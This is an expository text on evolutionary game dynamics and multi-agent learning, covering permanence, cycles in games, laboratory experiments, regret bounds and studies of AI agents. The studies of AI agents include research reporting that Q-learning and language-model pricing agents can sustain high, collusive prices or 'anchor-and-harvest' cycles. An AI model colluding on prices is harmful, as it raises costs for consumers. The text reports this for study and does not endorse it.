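Ecologists have a precise condition for a system that keeps all its types. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, call a system permanent if, from every start with all types present, the state eventually enters one fixed region away from the edge and stays there. In terms of shares, there must be a single floor $\delta > 0$ such that

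$$x_i(t) \ge \delta \quad \text{for every type } i \text{ and all } t > T.$$

The floor $\delta$ must not depend on the starting point, although the waiting time $T$ may. This is stricter than requiring each path to have some floor. The replicator dynamic in matching pennies or zero-sum rock-paper-scissors meets only the weaker requirement, because a path that starts closer to the edge has a lower floor. In a permanent system, a population recovers to the same floor even after a shock has pushed it close to the edge. Patel and Schreiber consider this the right notion of coexistence for ecosystems, which suffer rare large disturbances as well as frequent small ones.

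The test for permanence uses a product like the one that stays constant in zero-sum games, but with any positive weights $p_i$ that add up to one:

$$P(x) = \prod_i x_i^{\,p_i}.$$

$P$ is zero when any type is missing and positive otherwise. If $A$ is the payoff table, the replicator dynamic gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln P = p\cdot Ax - x\cdot Ax.$$

This is what a small group with the mix $p$ would earn in the population, minus the population's average payoff. If it were positive everywhere near the edge, every path there would move inwards. A weaker condition is enough: $\ln P$ may fall for a while near the edge, as long as it rises on average over a long stretch. Mathematicians therefore call $P$ an average Lyapunov function. Because payoffs are linear in the shares, only the rest points on the edge need checking. The system is permanent if some choice of weights satisfies

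$$p\cdot Ab > b\cdot Ab \quad \text{at every rest point } b \text{ on the edge.}$$

### Testing a payoff table

In one version of rock-paper-scissors, wins and losses are unequal. Each row gives one type's payoffs against the type named at the top of each column.

| | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −2 | 3 | 0 |

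When only two types are present, one always beats the other, so the only rest points on the edge are the three populations with a single type. The average payoff in each of these is zero, which leaves three inequalities:

- All rock: $p_P - 2p_S > 0$
- All paper: $3p_S - p_R > 0$
- All scissors: $2p_R - p_P > 0$

Equal weights fail the first inequality. But with $p_R = 1/3$, $p_P = 1/2$ and $p_S = 1/6$, the left-hand side of all three inequalities is $1/6$, so the game is permanent.

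Suitable weights exist exactly when the product of the three wins is greater than the product of the three losses. Here the products are 6 and 2. The loss can therefore be greater than the win at one stage of the cycle if the other stages make up for it. In a population of rock, for example, scissors lose more than paper wins. When the product of the losses is greater, every path that doesn't start at the equilibrium approaches the heteroclinic cycle. The May-Leonard model follows the same rule, with growth rates in place of wins and rates of decline in place of losses.

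A permanent system can stop cycling. Hofbauer and Sigmund note that the replicator dynamic has no limit cycles with three types, and a permanent rock-paper-scissors system converges to its equilibrium. With four types, it can have periodic attractors, and simulations also show chaotic ones. If such a system is permanent, the time average of each type's share still converges to its value at the one rest point where all types are present.

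An extra participant can also make a system permanent. Hofbauer and Sigmund (1989), in *On the stabilizing effect of predators and competitors on ecological communities*, proved that adding a suitable predator or fourth competitor can stabilise three species that would otherwise approach a heteroclinic cycle. If the added species is removed, the system collapses to a single species, and nobody can predict which one. They offer these models as thought experiments, since ecologists can't design a suitable predator at will.

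### People playing in the laboratory

Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013), in *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, had groups of eight people play for three minutes at a time. Each player earned money according to how their mixed strategy did against the group's average, and a coloured map on the screen showed which strategies were paying best. Players could change strategy at any moment in some sessions and once every nine seconds in others.

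The researchers compared payoff tables with the same equilibrium of 25% rock, 25% paper and 50% scissors. Relative to a tie, the "stable" game had wins of 60, 60 and 30 and losses of 12, 12 and 6. In the "unstable" games, the win and loss amounts were swapped. Theory therefore predicts convergence in the stable game. In the unstable games, it predicts a spiral to the edge under the replicator dynamic or a Shapley triangle under the best-response dynamic.

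When players could move at any time, they cycled in the predicted direction in every game. In the unstable games the swings were large, but they stayed smaller than the Shapley triangle and didn't approach the edge. Players earned between 48.8 and 50.7 on average, more than the equilibrium payoff of 48. In the stable game the swings usually shrank over successive periods, but levelled off at about 0.1 from the equilibrium.

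Cason and colleagues think the best explanation is that people choose good responses imprecisely. These errors keep every action in use, which stops the swings in the unstable games from reaching the edge. They can also let cycling persist in the stable game if players adjust in large enough steps. Results were less clear in the sessions with one choice every nine seconds, where the researchers found no significant cycles in the stable game. *A Comment on "Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game"* (2013) disputes this, reporting significant cycles in all those sessions after correcting two errors in the counting method.

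### How high the floor must be

The test for permanence proves that a floor exists but doesn't determine how high it is. In a population of a million, a floor of one in a billion is less than one individual, so it doesn't prevent extinction. Suppose members of a rare type reproduce at a rate of 1.25 and die at a rate of 1. If $n$ of them remain at the low point, the chance that all their descendants die out before the type becomes common again is about $(1/1.25)^n = 0.8^n$. With 10 left, the chance is 11%. With 50 left, it is 0.0014% per low point, or about 1.4% over a thousand low points.

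If we accept that risk, the floor must be 50 individuals, which is 0.005% of a population of a million but 5% of a population of 1,000. Bad seasons raise the floor further because they affect all members of a type at once. If a bad season could kill nine in ten, the floor would have to be 500 individuals for 50 to survive. A population of 1,000 could not meet that floor, because three types cannot each make up half of it.

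A test for persistence can account for milder, continuous noise. *Stationary distributions of persistent ecological systems* (2020) uses long-run growth rates that include the effects of a fluctuating environment. The three types persist if the product of the rates pushing the system away from the edge exceeds the product of the rates pulling it toward the edge, and the system goes to extinction if it is smaller.

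Yellow male lizards can also reappear after dying out, as long as the gene version they share with blue males survives. In *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game*, Corl, Guzman and colleagues (2026) found that nearly all blue and yellow males carry at least one copy of this version, and that they probably become blue if they win a territory and yellow if they don't. Orange males carry two copies of a different version. Biologists had assumed that each of the three types had its own version.

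Corl and colleagues simulated both genetic systems for 1,000 generations in populations of 100. The supposed three-version system lost a version in 91% of runs. The two-version system lost one in only 3% of runs when 40% of the males that could become blue or yellow became yellow, but the orange version took over if too few did. Wild populations have lost the three-type system on eight separate occasions, although it has survived elsewhere for millions of years.

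Permanence also applies only to the types already in the model. Uller and colleagues report in *Science* that three colour types of European wall lizard stayed in balance for about a million years. A new white-throated type recently appeared, and its success has upset that balance.

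## Do AI agents cycle or diverge in practice?

In early 2025, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) reported no known cases of chaotic learning dynamics in frontier AI systems. Most of the evidence then came from simple algorithms in small, abstract games. Researchers already knew that pricing and routing algorithms can cycle in simulations, and have since found that committees of language models can reach different decisions after trivial changes of wording. None of these studies proves chaos in the strict sense, and nearly all are laboratory experiments.

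The studies cover two kinds of system. In the first, learning agents change their strategies, as in the games discussed so far. In the second, language models converse, usually with fixed parameters, but the conversation can still cycle or diverge because each model's output can become part of another's input.

### Committees that diverge

Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, tested committees of five language-model agents. They wrote 12 policy scenarios, each with three options, covering immigration, health, income, climate, speech and AI governance (two scenarios per topic). Each committee deliberated for 20 rounds. In every round, each agent read the scenario, a table of the committee's current state and the most recent arguments, then wrote a new argument and gave a weight to each option. The models were fixed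 throughout.

The average of the five agents' weights gives the committee's position. Shimao and colleagues ran each committee about 20 times and measured $D(t)$, the average distance between the positions of different runs in round $t$. If this distance grows exponentially,

$$D(t) \approx D_0\,e^{\lambda t},$$

then $\lambda$ is the growth rate. They estimated it by fitting a straight line to $\ln D(t)$ over rounds 3 to 20.

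The cleanest test used a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on a single processor with all randomness removed, so repeating a run with the same text gave an identical result. Each scenario had 20 versions: the original, ten rephrasings and nine formatting changes. All were checked by hand to confirm that they kept the same facts and options. The committees still moved apart over the rounds in nearly all the scenarios, and they often recommended different options.

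Rewording the case also changed some decisions when each agent judged it once, on its own, but usually fewer than when the agents deliberated. Deliberation therefore tended to amplify differences that the wording had already caused, though not in every scenario.

Shimao and colleagues also tested commercial models, which they could reach only through the providers' servers. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, to zero. This time they kept the wording the same and simply repeated each run. Some committees used five copies of GPT-4.1-mini, while others mixed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. In some committees each agent also had a role, such as chair or defender of rights. These are the results for one of the health scenarios:

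| Committee | Growth rate per round | Growth in distance from round 3 to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, no roles | 0.0221 | 1.5-fold |
| Same model, with roles | 0.0541 | 2.5-fold |
| Mixed models, no roles | 0.0947 | 5-fold |
| Mixed models, with roles | 0.0519 | 2.4-fold |

Giving agents roles raised the growth rate when they all used the same model but lowered it when the models were mixed, so adding diversity does not always increase divergence. In committees with roles, the chair, whose job was to draw the arguments together, was often a strong source of instability. Removing the chair's instructions lowered the growth rate in all five scenarios tested, although the evidence was clear in only two.

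Shortening the agents' memory also slowed divergence. Cutting the window from 15 earlier arguments to 3 lowered the growth rate in all four scenarios where Shimao and colleagues tried it, and cutting it to 1 did so in both scenarios tested. Small differences therefore seem to grow partly because agents react repeatedly to old arguments. Even with the shorter memory, the runs still diverged in some cases.

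The commercial results are weaker evidence of amplification than the deterministic ones. Repeated runs differed even at temperature zero, so new noise may have entered in every round, and its effect can't be separated from the growth of earlier differences using the growth rate alone. The commercial results do show that an organisation can't rely on temperature zero to make a committee's decision repeatable.

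Shimao and colleagues call $\lambda$ an operational index of instability and say that it does not prove chaos. Two positions can only be a limited distance apart, so the distance can't keep growing exponentially, and 20 rounds are too few to show what happens after that growth stops. The runs might also separate because each is settling on a different option, just as two balls released on either side of a ridge move apart quickly at first but both come to rest. Either explanation is a problem for someone who has to rely on the committee's advice, because a single transcript doesn't show what the committee would have recommended if the question had been worded slightly differently.

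Even a limit on how far a committee can move is hard to justify in advance. In standard models of opinion, people repeatedly average their views with those of others, so the group never leaves the range of its starting opinions. If every member starts by giving an option between 40% and 60%, nobody can end at 80%. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports that some families of language models do move outside the starting range. *Certifying Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent Systems via Koopman Spectral Analysis* (2026) therefore looks for a way to certify whether a particular committee will settle, oscillate, split into camps or drift.

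### Behaviour that appears only in company

Tests of a single model may also miss how it behaves when it receives another model's messages. Li, Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Interaction Creates Dynamical AI Behavior Absent in Isolation*, connected two identical copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, for 200 rounds. They sorted each output into one of three categories: failed generations, a category labelled D, and everything else. At a temperature of 0.01, about 4% of each copy's outputs were D when it ran alone. When one copy received the other's messages but the other did not receive its replies, the receiver's share of D rose to about 25%, while the sender's stayed near 4%. When messages went both ways, the share rose in both copies.

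The receiver also failed far less often to generate text and switched between categories more often. Recorded messages from a third copy had about the same effect as a live sender, so this change did not depend on feedback between the two models.

The order of the messages also mattered. Li and colleagues sent GPT-2 five prewritten questions, four about hurting people and one about whether vaccines are bad. The model said vaccines were bad when that question came last. When they reversed the order, it said vaccines were good, and its answers to the other four questions also changed. These results show that an exchange of text can change a fixed model's behaviour without any learning. They are not estimates for modern systems, because GPT-2 is far weaker than current models and has no safety training.

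### Drivers who keep changing routes

Congestion games are among those in which most learning rules converge, but they can still produce cycles. Carissimo, Nagler and Nax (2025), in *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning*, simulated 100 agents that repeatedly chose between three routes: up, down and cross. If $u$, $d$ and $c$ are the shares of agents on each, the travel times are

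$$T_{\text{up}} = 1 + u + c, \qquad T_{\text{down}} = 1 + d + c, \qquad T_{\text{cross}} = 1 + c.$$

The cross route is never slower than the others. At the Nash equilibrium everyone uses it, and every journey takes 2 units of time. If half the agents went up and half went down, every journey would take 1.5. This is the Braess paradox, in which an extra road makes everyone's journey longer.

The agents used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards). Each agent kept an estimate $Q(a)$ of the travel time on each route. After taking route $a$ and measuring a time $r$, it updated that estimate by

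$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \alpha\,\big(r - Q(a)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. It then took the route with the shortest estimated time, except that it chose at random 1% of the time.

Average travel time did not settle at 2. In many settings it fell suddenly towards 1.5, climbed gradually back and then fell again. Carissimo and colleagues trace this to out-of-date estimates, because an agent updates only its estimate for the route it has just taken. When the cross route fills up, old estimates can make the other two routes look faster, and many agents leave. If 20 agents move to each of the other routes, journeys there take 1.8 and the cross route takes 1.6, so everyone is better off. But as agents rediscover that the cross route is the fastest, they drift back to it.

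The learning rate affected the shape of the cycle. At $\alpha = 0.7$ the cycles were short, with steep climbs, while at $\alpha = 0.01$ they were long and stayed close to the equilibrium for much of the time. Average journeys were shortest at learning rates between 0.6 and 0.8. When agents also updated their estimates for the routes they had not taken, the cycles could disappear if these updates used the full learning rate, but average journeys became longer.

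Independent designers are unlikely to keep these useful cycles going. If every other agent has a learning rate of 0.6, a designer can shorten its own agent's journeys by setting that agent's rate to about 0.01. Carissimo and colleagues found no learning rate that every designer would want to keep if all the others used it.

### Price cycles

Prices can follow a similar pattern. In an Edgeworth cycle, two sellers undercut each other until there is almost no profit left, then one raises its price sharply and the undercutting starts again. Whether this happens can depend on the price step, the smallest amount by which a price can change. *Price equilibria with positive margins in loyal-strategic markets with discrete prices* (2025) simulates manufacturers that take turns choosing the best response to each other's prices. They settle at an equilibrium when the price step is 0.8 or 5, but with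 a step of 0.02 the game has no equilibrium and they end up in an Edgeworth cycle.

Reinforcement learners can find such cycles for themselves. Carissimo and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Timo Klein in which Q-learners took turns setting prices and some learned to follow Edgeworth cycles. By the end of training they no longer explored at random, so their strategies had stopped changing even though the prices still moved. In the congestion game, by contrast, the agents never stop learning, and the cycle comes from the learning itself. A tester can therefore save and examine a finished pricing strategy, but can't do this with a strategy that is still changing.

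More advanced learners do not necessarily cycle. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) trained pairs of sellers with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement-learning method that uses neural networks and can choose any price in a range. After 50,000 rounds, he switched off learning and the random part of each strategy, then let the sellers continue. None of the 100 pairs ended in a price cycle. When he forced one seller to change its price for a single round, about half the pairs began to alternate between two prices, but the swings were small and died away. Because learning was off, this test shows that the finished strategies settle, but not whether further training would have changed them.

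Failure to converge can also defeat the purpose of a market's design. Second-price auctions are designed to produce honest bidding. The highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid one's true value. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which automated bidders in such auctions could fail to settle on bidding their true values.

### Language models as sellers

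A language model that sets prices falls between the two kinds of system. Its parameters are fixed, but it changes its prices in response to a record of past sales and its own notes. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied such sellers in a market where the cheapest seller gets all the customers. They first tested seven standard learning algorithms in all 28 possible pairs, including each algorithm with itself. After ten million rounds, prices in 25 of these markets were close to the competitive price.

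When language-model sellers competed against copies of themselves, prices depended on how the researchers had set up the sellers. Sellers could keep prices high if they saw the full price history, including their rival's prices, and chose a new price every round. Prices fell close to the competitive level when sellers saw only a summary of their own results and chose a set of price probabilities every 25 or 50 rounds.

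Cycles appeared when Bichler and colleagues mixed the designs or added sellers. In the runs below, the highest allowed price was 0.36, and with two sellers the competitive region ended at about 0.13. "Full-history" sellers see every past price. The "summary" seller in these runs chose its price probabilities every round.

| Sellers | What happened in one run of 300 rounds |
|---|---|
| One full-history, one summary, both see rival prices | Settled near 0.36 after about 45 rounds |
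| The same pair, but the summary seller can't see its rival's price | Repeated cycles, with an average price of about 0.26 |
| Three full-history sellers | Price repeatedly fell towards the competitive level, then jumped back up |
| Four full-history sellers | All four held 0.36 from round 74 |

Bichler and colleagues call the cycling pattern "anchor-and-harvest". One seller holds a high price, which lets the other earn good profits by pricing just below it. The first seller occasionally drops its price to win customers back, then returns to the high price. In the two-seller cycle, the summary seller earned 71% of the profit over the last 100 rounds, even though it had less information.

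Each row of the table describes a single run, so the difference between three and four sellers may be due to chance. A cycle that lasts 300 rounds could also still die out later, since some of the standard algorithms needed several million rounds to settle. Bichler and colleagues do not claim that these patterns are equilibria, because they did not test whether a seller could earn more by switching strategies.

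### Enforcement that arrives late

The routing cycles arose because agents acted on old information. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, calculated how much delay a group can tolerate when the old information is on the enforcer's side. In his model, $x$ is the share of agents that break a rule. Breaking it brings an advantage $a$, while punishment costs $C$. An authority punishes rule-breakers with a probability that rises with their number, but it acts on the share it saw $\Delta$ units of time ago:

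$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)\big[a - C\,p(x(t-\Delta))\big], \qquad p(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(x-x_c)}}.$$

This is the replicator dynamic with a delay. The threshold $x_c$ is the share at which the authority punishes half of the rule-breakers, and $k$ sets how sharply it responds around that point.

At the equilibrium $x^*$, the expected punishment cancels the advantage, so $p(x^*) = a/C$. Let $v$ be a small gap between $x$ and $x^*$. To a first approximation,

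$$\frac{dv}{dt} = -b\,v(t-\Delta), \qquad b = C\,x^*(1-x^*)\,p'(x^*).$$

Without a delay, the gap shrinks exponentially at the rate $b$. To find the delay at which it stops shrinking, we can look for an oscillation of constant size, $v = \cos(\omega t)$. Substituting this into the equation gives

$$\omega\sin(\omega t) = b\cos(\omega\Delta)\cos(\omega t) + b\sin(\omega\Delta)\sin(\omega t).$$

Both sides must match at every moment, so $\cos(\omega\Delta) = 0$ and $\omega = b\sin(\omega\Delta)$. The smallest delay that satisfies both conditions has $\omega\Delta = \pi/2$ and $\omega = b$. The slope of the response curve at equilibrium is $p'(x^*) = k\frac{a}{C}\left(1-\frac{a}{C}\right)$, so the critical delay is

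$$\Delta_c = \frac{\pi}{2b} = \frac{\pi}{2\,k\,a\,x^*(1-x^*)\left(1-\frac{a}{C}\right)}.$$

With $a = 0.5$, $C = 1$, $k = 10$ and $x^* = 0.3$, $b$ is 0.525 and the critical delay is about 2.99 units of time. Each oscillation takes four times as long, about 12 units, so the authority's response lags by a quarter of a cycle. Punishment is heaviest just as rule-breaking falls to its equilibrium level, and pushes it below that level. A gentler response allows more delay. For example, halving $k$ to 5 while keeping the same equilibrium doubles the critical delay to about 6.

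The linear equation can't show what happens beyond the critical delay, because it predicts oscillations that grow forever. Itkin included the next terms of the approximation and proved that they always restrain the growth. When the delay passes $\Delta_c$, the equilibrium becomes unstable and a stable limit cycle appears, growing continuously from zero size as the delay increases (a supercritical Hopf bifurcation). A delay slightly above the critical value therefore causes only a small oscillation, which might still satisfy a limit on rule-breaking.

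### Three kinds of agent under delay

Itkin then simulated 240 agents in a network of six communities. At each of 500 steps, every agent chose loyal, moderate or radical behaviour. Radical behaviour brought the highest reward but also the heaviest punishment. There were three types of agent. Fixed agents chose at random with constant probabilities. Reactive agents followed a threshold rule based on the delayed alarm level, their neighbours' behaviour and whether they had just been punished, and remembered nothing earlier. The third type used Q-learning. Itkin ran each setting 50 times and counted a run as a "runaway" if more than 40% of agents were radical at any time in its second half.

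| Delay in steps | Fixed agents | Reactive agents | Q-learning agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 80% | 18% |
| 8 | 0% | 96% | 32% |
| 14 | 0% | 96% | 50% |
| 20 | 0% | 96% | 66% |

The delay did not affect the fixed agents because they ignored the alarm, so they had no feedback loop. Reactive agents became radical whenever the alarm was low, and many had done so together by the time punishment arrived. Most of their runs were stable at a delay of 2 steps, and most ran away at 3. The similarity to the 2.99 calculated above is a coincidence, since the simulation's steps do not correspond to the equation's units of time.

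Itkin concludes that quick reactions to old signals cause the instability and that learning partly protects against it, because Q-learners' value estimates retain the effect of past punishments. But even without any delay, only about 42% of the Q-learners' runs were stable, compared with all of the reactive agents' runs. The study also tested just one reactive rule, and its percentages depend on the threshold for counting a run as a runaway. Raising that threshold from 40% to 50% radical agents lowers the reactive agents' runaway rate at a delay of 20 from 96% to 64%, although the order of the three types stays the same.

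Itkin also replaced the fixed authority with one that learned how hard to punish, using equally old information. With Q-learning agents and a delay of 6 steps, runaways fell from 32% to 20% of runs, while runs with smaller oscillations rose from 32% to 40%. The sample is small enough that the fall in runaways could be due to chance. If it is real, the learning authority mostly made the swings smaller rather than stopping them.

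## Is a good long-run average enough?

The drivers in Carissimo and colleagues' routing simulation never settled, yet their average journey was often shorter than at equilibrium. A planner who cares only about average travel time has no reason to object to such cycling. Averages are also the easiest thing to guarantee about a system that never settles. Many learning rules ensure low regret whatever the other agents do, and low regret is enough to prove some useful limits on averages.

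### From low regret to a limit on cost

Suppose every player uses a no-regret rule, and let $\pi(s)$ be the share of rounds in which the combination of actions $s$ occurs. In the long run, no player would have gained by sticking to one fixed action $a$:

$$\sum_s \pi(s)\,u_i(s) \;\ge\; \sum_s \pi(s)\,u_i(a, s_{-i}) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and action } a.$$

A joint distribution that satisfies all these inequalities is a coarse correlated equilibrium. The observed frequencies approach the set of these equilibria, but they may keep moving within it.

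In Shapley's game, if neither player has regret, together they earn an average of at least 2/3 per round, which is their total at the Nash equilibrium. Player 2 must play at least one of its three actions in a third or more of the rounds, so player 1 could earn at least 1/3 per round by always matching that action. A similar argument applies to player 2.

For larger games, computer scientists use Tim Roughgarden's idea of a smooth game, which Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, set out before criticising how researchers use it. Let $c_i(s)$ be player $i$'s cost and $C(s)$ the total cost. A game is $(\lambda, \mu)$-smooth if, for every pair of outcomes $r$ and $s$,

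$$\lambda\, C(r) + \mu\, C(s) \;\ge\; \sum_i c_i(r_i, s_{-i}).$$

The right-hand side adds up what each player would pay if it alone switched from $s$ to its part of $r$. Let $r$ be the cheapest outcome. Without regret, the players' average total cost $\bar C$ is no more than the average of the right-hand side, so $\bar C \le \lambda C(r) + \mu \bar C$. For $\mu$ below 1, this gives

$$\bar C \;\le\; \frac{\lambda}{1-\mu}\, C(r).$$

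The price of anarchy is the cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible cost. Roughgarden's bound on it is called robust because it covers all no-regret play as well as Nash equilibria. In congestion games where the delay on each road is a nonnegative constant plus a nonnegative multiple of the number of users, $\lambda = 5/3$ and $\mu = 1/3$, so the average cost is at most $\lambda/(1-\mu) = 2.5$ times the minimum.

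This bound covers the worst game in the class, so it can be very loose for a particular game. In the routing simulation, the best average journey takes 1.5 units of time. The bound therefore allows an average of 3.75, even though no journey in that network can take longer than 2.

An outcome can meet the cost bound and still be bad for everyone. In a version of an example from Piliouras and colleagues, ten drivers choose between two roads, and the delay on each road, in minutes, equals its number of users. The lowest total delay is 50, with five drivers on each road. If all ten take the same road, the total is 100, which is within the limit of 125. But each driver is then delayed by 10 minutes, while choosing a road at random would give an average delay of 5.5 minutes, whatever the others did. No-regret drivers wouldn't keep doing this, but the cost bound alone doesn't rule it out.

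The ratio also depends on how we measure costs. Adding the same fixed charge to every option brings the ratio closer to 1 without changing anyone's behaviour. Piliouras and colleagues show that the limit of 2.5 no longer holds if the formula for delay contains a negative constant, even when every actual delay is positive. In one of their games with two drivers, each driver's delay is $\epsilon$ if they share a road and $\epsilon^2$ if they don't. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the equilibrium where both choose at random has an average total delay about 50 times the minimum. A requirement stated in minutes or money avoids this problem.

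### Why averages converge under the replicator dynamic

Under the replicator dynamic, the logarithm of an action's share changes at a rate equal to its payoff advantage:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln x_{ij} = u_i(j, x_{-i}) - u_i(x).$$

Integrating from 0 to $T$ and dividing by $T$ gives

$$\frac{\ln x_{ij}(T) - \ln x_{ij}(0)}{T} = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T u_i(j, x_{-i})\,dt - \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T u_i(x)\,dt.$$

The right-hand side is player $i$'s regret about not always playing $j$. Since a share can't exceed 1, this regret is at most $\ln(1/x_{ij}(0))/T$, which tends to zero as $T$ grows. A player who starts with two equally likely actions has a total regret of at most $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, however long the game lasts.

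For the averages to converge, every share must also stay above some floor $\delta > 0$. The size of the left-hand side is then at most $\ln(1/\delta)/T$, so it can't be far below zero either. With a floor of 1%, after 1,000 units of time each action's average payoff is within 0.005 of the player's actual average payoff. In the limit, all of a player's actions earn the same on average.

In two-player games, and in networks of them, an action's payoff is linear in the other players' strategies, so its average payoff over time equals its payoff against their average strategies. Those average strategies leave every player indifferent between its actions, so they form a Nash equilibrium. If the game has only one equilibrium that uses every action, the averages converge to it.

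The argument fails without a floor on the shares. In Shapley's game, the smallest shares shrink exponentially, so their logarithms grow in magnitude in proportion to $T$ and the left-hand side doesn't vanish. The argument also doesn't carry over directly to multiplicative weights, because Cheung proved that a constant step size eventually pushes some share below any floor, even in zero-sum games.

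The same equation limits what players can gain from cycling. In these games, if every action's share stays above some fixed positive level and only one equilibrium uses every action, each player's average payoff equals its payoff at that equilibrium. Replicator learners can therefore average more than their equilibrium payoffs only if some shares come arbitrarily close to zero.

### Cycles that pay more than the equilibrium

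This happens in Shapley's game. Exactly one player succeeds at each step of the six-step cycle, so the players' payoffs total 1 each round, compared with 2/3 at the equilibrium.

Under fictitious play, both players benefit from the cycle, but neither player's average converges. After the first 12 runs, player 1 has succeeded in 87 of 214 rounds, or 41%. After the next run, the total is 188 of 315, or 60%. Because the runs keep growing by the same factor, player 1's average will continue to swing between about 41% and 59%. Low regret doesn't prevent these swings. Player 1's regret is zero after those 315 rounds, because always playing A would also have earned it 188.

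When a player's running average never converges, a requirement on it has to refer to its lower or upper limit, the lowest and highest levels the average keeps returning to. A minimum income has to hold at the lower limit, which is 0.41 here, and a maximum cost at the upper limit. The players' combined average does converge, because together they earn 1 in every round.

The gain can be much larger in the version of Jordan's game that Kleinberg and colleagues studied, where three players in a ring each try to differ from the one before. Together they earn $3M/(M+1)$ at the equilibrium and $M+1$ on the cycle, which is the highest total possible. With $M = 7$, the totals are 2.6 and 8. The ratio grows without limit as $M$ increases, so Ligett and Piliouras (2011) describe such cycles as arbitrarily better than the best equilibrium, even in a game of fixed size.

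Czechowski and Piliouras (2022), in *Poincaré-Bendixson Limit Sets in Multi-Agent Learning*, proved a more general guarantee for rings of any size in which each player has two actions and responds only to the player before it. Under further conditions on the payoffs, which still hold after small changes to the payoffs, the lower limit of the average total payoff is at least the total at the worst Nash equilibrium. As in Shapley's game, this is because there is an equilibrium at which each player earns only what it could guarantee for itself, and a player without regret earns at least that much. The theorem covers the replicator dynamic and related rules in continuous time. In their simulation of the ring game with five players and $M = 3$, play approached a cycle with a total payoff of 8, compared with 3.75 at the equilibrium.

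### Predicting the average of a cycle

Benaïm and colleagues suggested using the average of the cycle to predict how people will play when the equilibrium is unstable. They call this average the TASP, for "time average of the Shapley polygon". It is the average state over one lap of the polygon under the best-response dynamic.

In the rock-paper-scissors game where losses outweigh wins, the corners of the triangle are enough to calculate the average that players approach if they discount the past only slightly. On each side, the shares of the two unused actions shrink in proportion to $e^{-t}$. On the paper side they shrink by a factor of 2.7, which takes $\ln 2.7 \approx 0.99$ units of time. The scissors side takes 1.06 and the rock side 0.84. Dividing each time by the total gives an average of 29% rock, 34% paper and 37% scissors.

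Those figures are too close to the equilibrium for an easy test. *A Simple Test of Learning Theory* reports laboratory games in which average play was close to equilibrium even though there were strong cycles in the data. Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2009), in *Testing the TASP*, therefore added a fourth action, called Dumb, to separate the two predictions. These are the payoffs in their unstable game:

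| | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors | Against Dumb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 90 | 0 | 120 | 20 |
| Paper | 120 | 90 | 0 | 20 |
| Scissors | 0 | 120 | 90 | 20 |
| Dumb | 90 | 90 | 90 | 0 |

A tie on rock, paper or scissors earns 60 in the stable game and 90 in the unstable game, while a win earns 150 in the stable game and 120 in the unstable game. Both games have the same single equilibrium, where players choose Dumb half the time and each other action a sixth of the time, for an average payoff of 45. Fictitious play leads to this equilibrium in the stable game, but in the unstable game it leads to a triangular cycle on which nobody plays Dumb, so the TASP predicts a frequency of zero for Dumb. The average payoff is also higher on this cycle than at the equilibrium, since any group that avoids Dumb in the unstable game earns at least 70 on average.

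Cason and colleagues ran each game at two exchange rates between points and dollars, one 2.5 times the other. People choose less carefully when little is at stake, so higher stakes should bring behaviour closer to each theory's predictions. A theory of equilibrium with random errors therefore predicts that players will choose Dumb more often at higher stakes in both games. Learning theory predicts that they will choose it less often in the unstable game, as long as choices are precise enough for the cycle to appear.

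Players chose Dumb less often in the unstable game with high stakes than in the other three treatments, and their play was further from equilibrium. But the frequency of Dumb stayed well above zero. The experiment supports learning theory on the direction of the change, though the TASP did not accurately predict how often people would play Dumb.

### What low regret still allows

Players can have low regret even if they always choose actions that are worse than an available alternative. Piliouras and colleagues show this with two drivers and two roads, where the delay on each road equals its number of users. Each driver can also pay a charge of 0.4, which has no effect on the journey. Suppose both drivers always pay the charge and swap roads each day, so they never share one. Each then loses 1.4 a day. A driver who had always taken one road without paying would have shared it half the time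 and lost 1.5 a day on average. Neither driver therefore has any regret, although each could save 0.4 a day by making the same trips without paying.

To show that learners can reach this outcome, Piliouras and colleagues constructed an algorithm that follows a fixed timetable and switches to an ordinary no-regret rule if the costs differ from the expected costs. The algorithm is contrived, since a rule such as multiplicative weights would steadily shift probability from each charged option to the free one. Still, the construction shows that a low-regret requirement needs a separate ban on pointless actions, or a stricter measure of regret.

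Swap regret is stricter. It measures how much a player would have gained by replacing one action with another every time it used the first. In the example above, each driver's swap regret is 0.4 a day, so drivers following a rule with low swap regret can't keep paying the charge.

Play can still be chaotic when swap regret is as low as theory allows. Piliouras and colleagues proved this for a game with six players, each with two actions, who follow the replicator dynamic. With only two actions per player, the limit on ordinary regret also limits swap regret, which falls in proportion to $1/T$. The players' strategies move chaotically even though their average strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium.

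Piliouras and colleagues built this game by giving each player in a known chaotic system a twin. The chaos lasts only if every player starts with exactly its twin's strategy. In ten simulations where the twins' starting strategies differed by about 0.00001, the paths left the chaotic region and approached various cycles at the edge of the state space. Four players ended up always taking the same action, while the other two kept oscillating, and the starting differences determined which cycle they reached. An observer is therefore unlikely to see lasting chaos in this game, but low swap regret doesn't make the players settle.

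### A perfect average with a high cost

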